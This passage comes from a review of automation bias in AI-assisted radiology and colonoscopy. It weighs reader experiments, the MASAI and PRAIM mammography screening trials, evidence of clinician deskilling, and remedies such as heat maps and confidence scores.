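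Taib and colleagues found harm from missing marks but not from false ones, whereas Kim and colleagues found that false marks misled radiologists. Their choice of cases explains some of this disagreement. The healthy women in the Nottingham test had such difficult mammograms that a typical reader wrongly recalled 11 of 14 without the software, so false marks could hardly make the results much worse. When the Munich radiologists read alone, they were certain that most of the wrongly marked arteries were normal, so there was plenty of room for false marks to sway them.

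The readers also differed. The Nottingham readers all worked in a screening programme, where they rejected suspicious-looking but harmless findings every day. In Munich, nearly all of the effect came from the residents. The Nottingham readers could also see a score beside each mark, which may have helped them judge which marks to take less seriously.

Residents in Cîrlig's experiment were about four times as likely to change the BI-RADS category in the direction the software suggested when it reported high suspicion as when it found nothing. They raised the category in 63 of 330 readings (19.1%) when the software reported high suspicion, and lowered it in 67 of 1,460 readings (4.6%) when it found nothing. Many of these changes were improvements, so the figures measure the software's influence, not harm.

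Harm also depends on how often each error occurs. Kim and colleagues consider an aneurysm detector with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%. Among 1,000 people, 2% of whom have an aneurysm, it would raise about 162 false alarms and miss about two aneurysms. Only one alarm in 10 would be real. Kim and colleagues give one in nine, apparently because they divided the true alarms by the false ones instead of by all alarms. Even if a missing mark is more likely to mislead an experienced reader, false marks give readers many more chances to make a mistake.

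Missing marks probably do more harm per error, because a missed cancer or aneurysm can be fatal and experienced readers seem to have little defence against them. False marks could still cause more unnecessary examinations in total, especially where residents read the scans. This fits the previous section's concern that a human check may protect patients better from needless recalls than from missed disease, but the evidence for that concern depends heavily on one experiment with 10 readers.

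### How far experience protects

Experience helped in almost every experiment that compared groups. In Dratsch's study, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggested category was too high, the inexperienced group scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced group. The neuroradiologists in Munich showed no overall shift towards false marks, and misleading estimates hardly hurt the senior residents in the language-model experiment.

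The Nottingham readers are an important exception, because they had a median of 14 years' experience and still found far fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. This is probably because a false mark shows the expert where to look. A neuroradiologist who sees a mark on a vessel loop recognises the loop and dismisses the mark. When the software misses a tumour, she must search the whole image for it, and her knowledge of what tumours look like does not help until she finds it.

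Experienced clinicians may be misled less often by the software's errors mainly because they already know the answer. A radiologist who is 95% sure that a mass is malignant should overrule the software's low risk estimate, while a first-year resident who is 60% sure has good reason to defer. The resident who defers will be wrong more often when the software is wrong, but isn't necessarily giving its advice too much weight. None of these experiments compared novices and experts on cases where both were equally sure beforehand, which would be necessary to separate skill from resistance to the software.

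Aubreville reports that experienced pathologists and those more confident in their own ability relied less on AI, which protects them from bad advice but could also make them ignore good advice. Rainey's radiographers seem to have avoided this problem. Their accuracy fell less than the students' when the software was wrong and rose slightly more when it was right, but the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant.

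A hospital therefore has good reason not to let its most junior residents oversee imaging AI alone, but it cannot assume that a senior radiologist will notice what the AI has missed.

### From the test set to the reading room

Cancer was present in 40 of the 60 mammograms in the Nottingham test, compared with about one in 200 in European screening. People find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Readers in ordinary screening expect nearly every woman to be healthy, so they would probably find fewer than 39% of the cancers that the software missed. They would also find fewer of these cancers without AI, so the drop in detection caused by the software could be smaller or larger than 32 points.

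The same selection of cases makes relying on the software look less reasonable than it is. In the test, 14 of the 20 women whom the software judged negative had cancer, whereas screening at the German sites found cancer in about one in 5,800 such women. A reader who had learned from screening like that to trust a negative result would do badly in the test, even though that trust would serve her well in practice.

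Frequent errors can also make people more careful. During Rainey's experiment, trust in AI fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers. Radiologists who use accurate screening software see few errors that would make them more careful, so in this respect reader studies may understate how strongly people rely on AI.

Taken out of context, these percentages greatly overstate how many patients are affected. The drop from 71% to 39% applies only to cancers that the software misses. If software missed 10% of all cancers, the same drop would lower a programme's overall sensitivity by 3.2 percentage points, before counting any extra cancers that the marks helped readers to find. Screening trials measure the net effect directly.

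Simulated tools can make wrong suggestions seem more or less harmful than they would be in practice. Real software tends to fail on difficult images, many of which radiologists would also misjudge alone. A researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to an image that most radiologists would have read correctly, so it can cause more additional errors. But planted errors can also be unusually easy to notice, as when a risk estimate is off by 80 percentage points. Taib and Kim avoided both problems by using real errors from commercial products, although they still chose which errors to include.

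Readers in an experiment know that their mistakes will not harm patients, so they may make less effort and follow the software more readily than they would at work. They can also recall women without causing biopsies or anxiety, which may explain some of the very low specificity in Nottingham and would help them catch cancers. They probably find it easier to reject a false mark because they cannot be sued, given what the two Munich radiologists said about following up marks they did not believe.

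Working conditions also affect whether clinicians notice errors. Kim and colleagues suspect that their radiologists looked more thoroughly than usual because they were told to search for aneurysms. In Aubreville's experiment, time pressure did not make participants abandon correct judgments for wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. A radiologist near the end of a long list is probably more vulnerable to wrong advice than one in a quiet test room, though how much more is unknown.

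A long record of correct AI output is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists 10 correct suggestions before the first wrong one could appear, and Kim and colleagues showed theirs five correct examples. A screening radiologist may see thousands of correct "normal" tags before the AI tags a cancer as normal, and no experiment described here tested how radiologists read an image after that many correct tags.

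## Do the gains of AI-assisted reading outweigh the errors it induces?

When software misses a cancer, a reader who relies on it may miss that cancer too, but the same software helps her find others. A short calculation shows how much help it has to give. Suppose the software misses a share *m* of all cancers, and readers find 32 percentage points fewer of those than they would have found alone, as in the Nottingham eye-tracking experiment. To break even, the software must raise their sensitivity on the remaining cancers by

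0.32 × *m* / (1 − *m*).

If the software misses 10% of cancers, readers must find about 3.6 percentage points more of the cancers it detects to break even. If it misses 20%, they must find 8 points more. In the second case, out of 1,000 cancers, the software misses 200, and readers using it miss 64 of those that they would have found unaided, so they must find an extra 64 among the other 800.

This illustration relies on one small study, and the real loss could be much smaller or larger than 32 points. The formula also leaves out false alarms, reading time and the possibility that some of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone.

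Norwegian data give a rough estimate of *m*. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that Transpara version 1.7 gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. If any lower score counts as a miss, and the mix of cancers is the same as in ordinary Swedish screening, *m* is about 24% and the break-even gain is about 10 points.

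That figure is too pessimistic, because it is based mostly on interval cancers, which radiologists had already missed without the software. Of every 355 cancers, the software would give a low score to about 85, but radiologists working alone would have found only 34 of those. In Nottingham, the readers' detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, a loss of 45% of the cancers they had found unaided. At that rate, readers would lose about 15 of the 34 cancers, and a gain of less than 6 percentage points in detection among the other 270 would make up for the loss.

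### A warning from older software

Radiologists have previously adopted detection software without good evidence that it helped. US regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon began paying extra for it. By 2008 radiologists used it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

A 2007 study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues covered 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a change that could easily have been due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed (4.15 before and 4.20 after).

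In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues published a study of more than 625,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost the same. Among radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was significantly lower with it.

Neither study assigned CAD at random, so facilities or radiologists that used it may have differed in other ways. But together they covered about a million mammograms and found no gain in accuracy, although smaller tests had looked promising. Today's software is considerably more accurate than CAD and produces fewer false marks, but that accuracy may not carry over to patient care. It has to be measured in a working screening programme, which two large studies have now done.

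### The Swedish trial and the German study

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to have their mammograms read with Transpara or by standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found, the recalls and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers from two years of follow-up.

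Earlier sections drew on the German study, PRAIM, for reading times and "normal" tags. It covered 12 screening sites and was larger, but it was not randomised. Eisemann and colleagues compared 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used software from the company Vara with 201,079 for whom neither did. The German rates in the table are statistically adjusted.

| | MASAI with AI | MASAI without AI | PRAIM with AI | PRAIM without AI |
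|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 21 | 19 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | At least two per woman | At least two per woman |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | Not reported | Not reported |

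In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings than radiologists without it. There were 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, so treatment has a better chance of success.

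The Swedish radiologists kept a good deal of control, even where only one of them read an examination. They could see the risk score from the start, but the marks on the image stayed hidden until they finished reading and switched them on. The trial's organisers told them to recall women in the riskiest 1% of examinations unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the software placed in this group. Hernström and colleagues take this as proof that the low rate of false alarms depends heavily on radiologists making the final decision. It also shows that these radiologists did not simply follow a high score, even though their instructions favoured recall.

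PRAIM found 17.6% more cancers with AI, at about the same recall rate. Two radiologists still read every examination, so the study could not show a reduction in the number of readings. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software, and the other did not see its results. If automation bias led the radiologist using the software to accept a wrong "normal" tag, the other could still flag the cancer.

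The German result is less certain than the Swedish one because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some of them read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious images. This moved cancers into the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues therefore abandoned their original analysis and gave most weight to readers who worked both with and without the AI. The AI group had the higher recall rate before this adjustment (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) and the lower one after it. Other statistical methods gave similar results, but a randomised trial would have avoided the problem, and the authors include Vara staff.

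More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form that may never become dangerous. Detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Finding DCIS early may prevent an invasive cancer, or it may lead to unnecessary surgery. MASAI is more reassuring, since it found no increase in low-grade DCIS and most of its extra cancers were invasive.

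### Why good totals can coexist with automation bias

A trial's overall result reflects both the cancers that the software helped readers find and those it led them to miss. MASAI's gain of 6.7 percentage points in sensitivity is therefore compatible with no automation bias or with a good deal of it. If the software missed 10% of cancers and had no effect on how readers handled those, readers' sensitivity must have risen by 7.4 points on the other cancers. If it instead lowered their sensitivity by 32 points on the 10% it missed, the rise on the others must have been 11 points. In the second case, a hospital that eliminated the bias could raise overall sensitivity by a further three points, to nearly 84%.

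The gains and losses also fall on different women. A woman whose cancer the software misses may be worse off than if she had been screened without it, even though women as a group are better off. The software may also miss some types of cancer more often than others. MASAI radiologists found more of most types with AI, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 with AI and 40 without), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The numbers are small, so the difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that does not support the idea that the software gives lobular cancers low scores.

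Both research teams expected the software to sway the readers and counted on it. Hernström and colleagues wanted to introduce a "beneficial bias", in which radiologists who knew an examination was low-risk would recall fewer healthy women, and those who knew it was high-risk would miss fewer cancers. Eisemann and colleagues write that the "normal" tag may exploit automation bias to reduce unnecessary recalls. Following a well-founded score is often sensible, as the earlier discussion of reliance showed, but the influence that reduces unnecessary recalls can also lead a radiologist not to recall a woman with a faint tumour.

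The German data allow a rough estimate of how many cancers radiologists may have missed because of the "normal" tag, since the software scored every woman's mammogram, including those in the comparison group. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged "normal", or one in about 7,700. In the comparison group they found 25 among 107,164, or one in about 4,300. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36, so the tag may have led its radiologists to miss about 16. By contrast, the safety-net alerts led to 204 diagnoses, although the other reader might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

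On these figures the gains were more than 10 times the losses, but the estimate of 16 is uncertain. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 20 times. Radiologists may also have switched to the older program when a "normal" examination worried them, which would have moved any cancer it contained into the comparison group. The AI group also recalled slightly more of the women whom the software had tagged "normal" (12.3 per 1,000 against 10.8), whereas fewer recalls would be expected if the tag had made radiologists complacent. The comparison leaves out undetected cancers in both groups.

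There is some evidence that seeing the software's output does more good than harm overall. Hernström and colleagues point out that two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, found only 4% to 5% more cancers when they added AI to a single human reading. In the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did not see the AI's result when they read the images, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. MASAI's much larger gain might be due to the information it gave readers, but it might equally be due to different software or a different study design, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

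### Interval cancers as a check

A screening programme can find more cancers without helping patients, if the extra ones are harmless. It can also miss cancers without anyone noticing, because the detection rate excludes tumours that both the software and the radiologist overlook. Some of these tumours are later diagnosed as interval cancers. The interval cancer rate is the most direct measure of such misses available within a few years, and it does not depend on the judgement of either the radiologist or the software.

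MASAI's result on interval cancers is good but not decisive. There were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so. It showed that AI with far fewer human readings was not much worse than double reading, but not that AI reduced interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are favourable, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

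Interval cancers are also an insensitive measure of reader error, because many were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Radiologists found no sign of cancer in 82 cases (69%), even in retrospect, and the other 37 (31%) were potentially missed. If the Swedish proportions are similar, a reader could have caught about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the comparison group. Ten extra misses due to automation bias would raise the number of catchable cancers by a third but the total by only 11%, which a trial of this size cannot distinguish from chance.

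Like the detection rate, the interval cancer rate is a net figure. Cancers that the software caught early no longer appear as interval cancers, and this can offset others that readers missed because of the software. Missed cancers that grow slowly may not surface until the next screening round. A sharper test would be to run the software retrospectively on the mammograms of MASAI's comparison group, then compare what happened to women with low scores in both groups. If automation bias were causing readers to miss cancers, the AI group should have fewer cancers found at screening among these women and more interval cancers afterwards. Most low-scoring examinations in the AI group had only one reader, and the comparison would have to allow for that.

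PRAIM cannot yet provide this check because its 2025 report covers cancers diagnosed through screening and leaves interval cancers to a later follow-up. The follow-up will also help to show whether radiologists were right to reject just over half of the safety-net alerts they saw, or dismissed cancers that the software had correctly marked.

### Radiologists who use AI too little

The errors considered so far come from relying too much on the software. Agarwal and colleagues found evidence of too little reliance in an experiment where 180 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI prediction, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The software alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, so its predictions should have improved their accuracy if they had weighed them correctly. On average, the radiologists were no more accurate with the predictions, and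 they took longer. The clinical history did make them more accurate.

The average combined two opposite effects. Radiologists became more accurate when the software was confident that a disease was present or absent, and less accurate when it gave a middling probability. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to automation neglect combined with radiologists' mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

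An invented example shows how these mistakes can interact. A radiologist puts the chance of disease at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and the software's result, taken alone, is nine times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. But the software is partly reacting to a shadow she has already taken into account, so its result should only triple her odds, which raises the chance to 25%. If she overlooks the overlap and multiplies by nine, she gets 50%. If she also gives the software half its proper weight on a log scale, she multiplies by three and gets back to 25%. The errors cancel out for this patient, but they will not for one where the overlap is smaller or the weight is different. Telling radiologists to trust AI more could therefore make some of their decisions worse.

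Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either the software or a radiologist than to a radiologist assisted by software. Their study is the main experimental support for dividing cases between software and radiologists. However, its radiologists read chest X-rays for an experiment and had little time to learn how the tool behaved. The correct answers came from other radiologists' readings, not from biopsies or later outcomes. In MASAI, by contrast, readers used one product for up to 20 months and learned the results when recalled women had further tests, and assisted reading found more cancers.

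MASAI nevertheless gives some support to dividing the work, because its software also decided whether an examination would have one reader or two, and the whole saving in readings came from that decision. Eisemann and colleagues took division further by recalculating PRAIM's results as if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged "normal". The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Compared with double reading without AI, detection would still have been 16.7% higher, barely less than the 17.6% increase achieved when radiologists read everything, and the recall rate would have been 15.0% lower.

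On those figures, human reading of the "normal" examinations added very little. But the calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images just as well if nearly all the easy ones were removed from their worklist. It also cannot include cancers that radiologists missed under a "normal" tag, so it understates what careful human reading of these images might achieve. Only a trial that leaves images unread by radiologists and then counts interval cancers can properly test dividing the reading between AI and radiologists.

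Even if dividing cases between AI and radiologists works, hospitals still have to decide which radiologists should use AI on the cases that people read. In 2024 Feiyang Yu and several members of Agarwal's team analysed how AI assistance affected 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Some radiologists improved and others got worse. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. Wrong predictions from the software reduced accuracy overall.

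This is compatible with the experiments in the previous section, where experienced readers usually resisted wrong advice better, because a senior radiologist may lose less when the software is wrong but also gain less when it is right. Seniority is therefore a poor guide to the net effect, and a hospital cannot sensibly divide work by job title. It could divide work by how confident the software is, as Agarwal's results suggest, or measure how each radiologist performs with and without the tool. The second option takes more effort but relies on fewer assumptions.

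### Loss of skill

Even if AI improves results today, it could weaken the skills of the people who are supposed to oversee it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

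Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

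Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to automated support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. This would be a change in attention more than a loss of knowledge, which seems plausible, since doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that they don't conclude hospitals should avoid AI.

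The design leaves room for other explanations. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards (with and without AI). Venet Osmani, professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that this increase in workload might be responsible. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the problem and attribute the increase to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that the records do not show. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

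Other details make the result harder to interpret. The study had no comparison centres that carried on without AI, so it cannot separate the software's effect from anything else that changed that winter. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest, as would happen if those centres' autumn rates had been high by chance. Doctors found just as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. With the software on, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the same doctors had achieved before it arrived. Either the loss of attention was so large that the software could not make up for it, or something unrelated to AI had made adenomas harder to find or less common.

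A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is easier to record than adenoma detection but less well validated as a measure of quality.

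| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Adjusting for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as big as the Polish one.

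The trials also measured different things. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may be temporary and disappear once the software is gone. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegians paid the software too little attention to become dependent on it. They did no better with AI than without it, and some of their colleagues found its alert sound disturbing.

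Two other studies offer some evidence against a general loss of skill. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors who performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues note, however, that ordinary learning over three years could hide a modest harmful effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

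None of this research involved radiologists, who can return to a still image, whereas a colonoscopist has to steer the camera and search a moving one. The Polish result still matters for interpreting the screening trials. Budzyń and colleagues argue that if regular use of AI makes doctors worse without it, randomised trials will exaggerate its benefit, because the same doctors also treat the comparison group. MASAI is open to this objection because its 16 radiologists rolled a dice before each session to decide whether to read with AI or without it.

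Exposure to AI could explain MASAI's whole gain in detection only if it had caused radiologists to miss about 22% of the cancers in the comparison group. The Polish fall was about 21% in relative terms, so an effect of this size is conceivable. It is still unlikely, because two radiologists read each examination in the comparison group, and both would have had to overlook the cancer.

The trial's figures are not enough to answer the question. According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it among the first 80,033 participants. Subtracting these from the final totals gives roughly 7.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.5 without it among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that readers grew more skilled with the software and more trusting of it, which would explain the rise. The fall in the comparison group is consistent with a loss of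 unaided skill, but the later rate is based on fewer than 60 cancers, so the fall could easily be chance. The four Swedish sites could check for a loss of skill by comparing detection rates in the trial's double readings with their own rates from the years before the software arrived.

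## Can training, display design or reading order reduce automation bias?

A remedy for automation bias should help readers correct more of the software's errors without leading them to reject more of its correct results. If a display made radiologists distrust every mark, they would recall fewer healthy women, but they would also miss the extra cancers that readers found with AI in the MASAI trial. Only some experiments have measured both effects.

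### Explanations and heat maps

Heat maps are meant to show doctors when the software is relying on an irrelevant part of the image, so that they discount its advice.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians used case histories, laboratory results and chest X-rays to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely if the patient was 80 or older (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). About half of the clinicians also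 saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% unaided and about 11 points lower with the biased model. Adding heat maps reduced that loss by only about two points, which could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so heat maps might still offset a good part of the loss. The participants were also not radiologists, who may recognise more quickly that bone density has no bearing on pneumonia. But a heat map shows only which part of the image the software relied on, and the clinician has to work out why that matters.

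The type of explanation can change how quickly doctors accept advice. In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was wrong in about a quarter of cases. One group saw boxes around the features behind the advice, and the other saw a typical example of the suggested disease. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct in 92.8% of cases and those who saw examples in 85.3%. When it was wrong, they were correct in 23.6% and 26.1% of cases, a difference that could easily be chance. Physicians who saw boxes accepted the advice faster whether it was right or wrong, so the boxes increased their trust without helping them distinguish right advice from wrong. The experiment had no group without explanations, and it included too few wrong suggestions to show whether boxes cause more errors.

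Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, studied the quality of explanations as well as their type. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had been trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images: 20 with the AI's advice alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The advice was right 70% of the time. Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heat map reduced it. Three radiologists' ratings of how factually correct each explanation was helped to predict when participants went wrong. Factually correct explanations of wrong diagnoses persuaded participants to accept them, while poor explanations helped participants notice the AI's mistakes but also made them less likely to accept correct advice.

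An explanation helps only if its quality depends on whether the advice is right. Suppose the software is right in 70% of cases, and its explanation looks sound for 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A sound-looking explanation should then raise a reader's trust only from 70% to 76%, and a reader who accepts all such advice will accept a wrong answer about one time in four. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a small observation and interview study of cancer staging, illustrates this danger. It reports that the format closest to clinical reasoning generated the strongest trust. A simpler format let radiologists check individual lesions, but not the logic that turned those lesions into a cancer stage.

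*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a more favourable result for radiologists looking for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those given AI with heat maps reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those given AI without explanations. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms. These figures imply a specificity of about 77% with heat maps and 68% without.

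Pesapane's experiment in Milan gives the strongest support for heat maps. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heat maps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggested categories by one step. When radiologists saw the advice before making their own decision, it misled them in 36.1% of the altered cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them. AuntMinnieEurope reports a smaller effect after statistical adjustment, equivalent to a fall from 36% to roughly 24%. Accuracy on the unaltered cases was 90.1% with AI and heat maps, compared with 86.2% unaided, so the radiologists did not generally reject good advice.

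However, the heat-map round always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The heat maps also presumably reflected the software's original output, not the altered category, and the mismatch could have alerted the radiologists. Real software errors may not produce this mismatch, because the heat map comes from the same mistaken calculation.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

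Doctors' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations make them safer. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that AI should explain its diagnosis. The physicians rated a box combined with a written report most highly. Yet across all explanation types, half the participants trusted false diagnoses.

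Heat maps probably help readers reject some false marks, but when the software misses a cancer, it usually has no region to highlight. In the Nottingham experiment, the harm came from unmarked cancers.

The AI Act does not require heat maps, and adding one does not show that radiologists will catch more errors. Article 13 requires enough transparency for hospitals to interpret the output, but the instructions must cover the tool's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Article 14 gives interpretation tools as an example of what can help overseers interpret results correctly.

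### Boxes, and whether the AI's result stays on file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested two simpler changes. They varied whether a box outlined the suspicious area and whether radiologists believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. In the last three sessions, the radiologists also saw results that they believed came from AI but that the researchers had chosen. These results were wrongly "normal" for four patients with cancer and wrongly "abnormal" for eight healthy ones.

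The table covers only those 12 patients. It leaves out one radiologist, who had doubted the cover story.

| Session | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for CT |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

In this experiment, radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had wrongly classified as normal when the display included boxes, even though those cancers had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes save radiologists effort on the abnormal cases and leave them more attention for the rest. The boxes also helped radiologists find more of the cancers that the AI had correctly classified as abnormal.

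But the evidence is weak. Five radiologists each read four cancers, which makes 20 readings per session, so the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. The session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time. Even with boxes, they missed far more of these cancers than they had without AI.

Deleting the AI's result had a smaller effect. Radiologists sent fewer healthy patients for CT when they believed nobody would keep the AI's result, a difference of about two readings in 40. The reduction in missed cancers could easily be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues think agreeing with AI feels legally safer when a record of disagreement would exist. Nobody could be sued in the experiment, so the pressure to agree may be stronger in a hospital.

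This remedy conflicts with the AI Act, which requires hospitals to keep any AI logs they control for at least six months. A hospital could keep the AI's result only in the log and not in the patient's file, but a radiologist who knew about the log might feel the same pressure to agree. Deleting the result everywhere would also destroy the evidence a hospital needs to check whether its readers are biased.

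### Confidence scores and the threshold for a mark

RSNA reports that Dratsch proposed showing readers how confident the software is. A radiologist could then give more weight to a mark scored 95 than to one scored 12. This works only if the scores are reliable and readers respond to the number rather than just the presence of a mark.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) suggests that the second condition often fails. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The software gave each finding a confidence level and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or above. A finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, yet radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold (60% to 65%) and only 20% of those just below it (55% to 59%).

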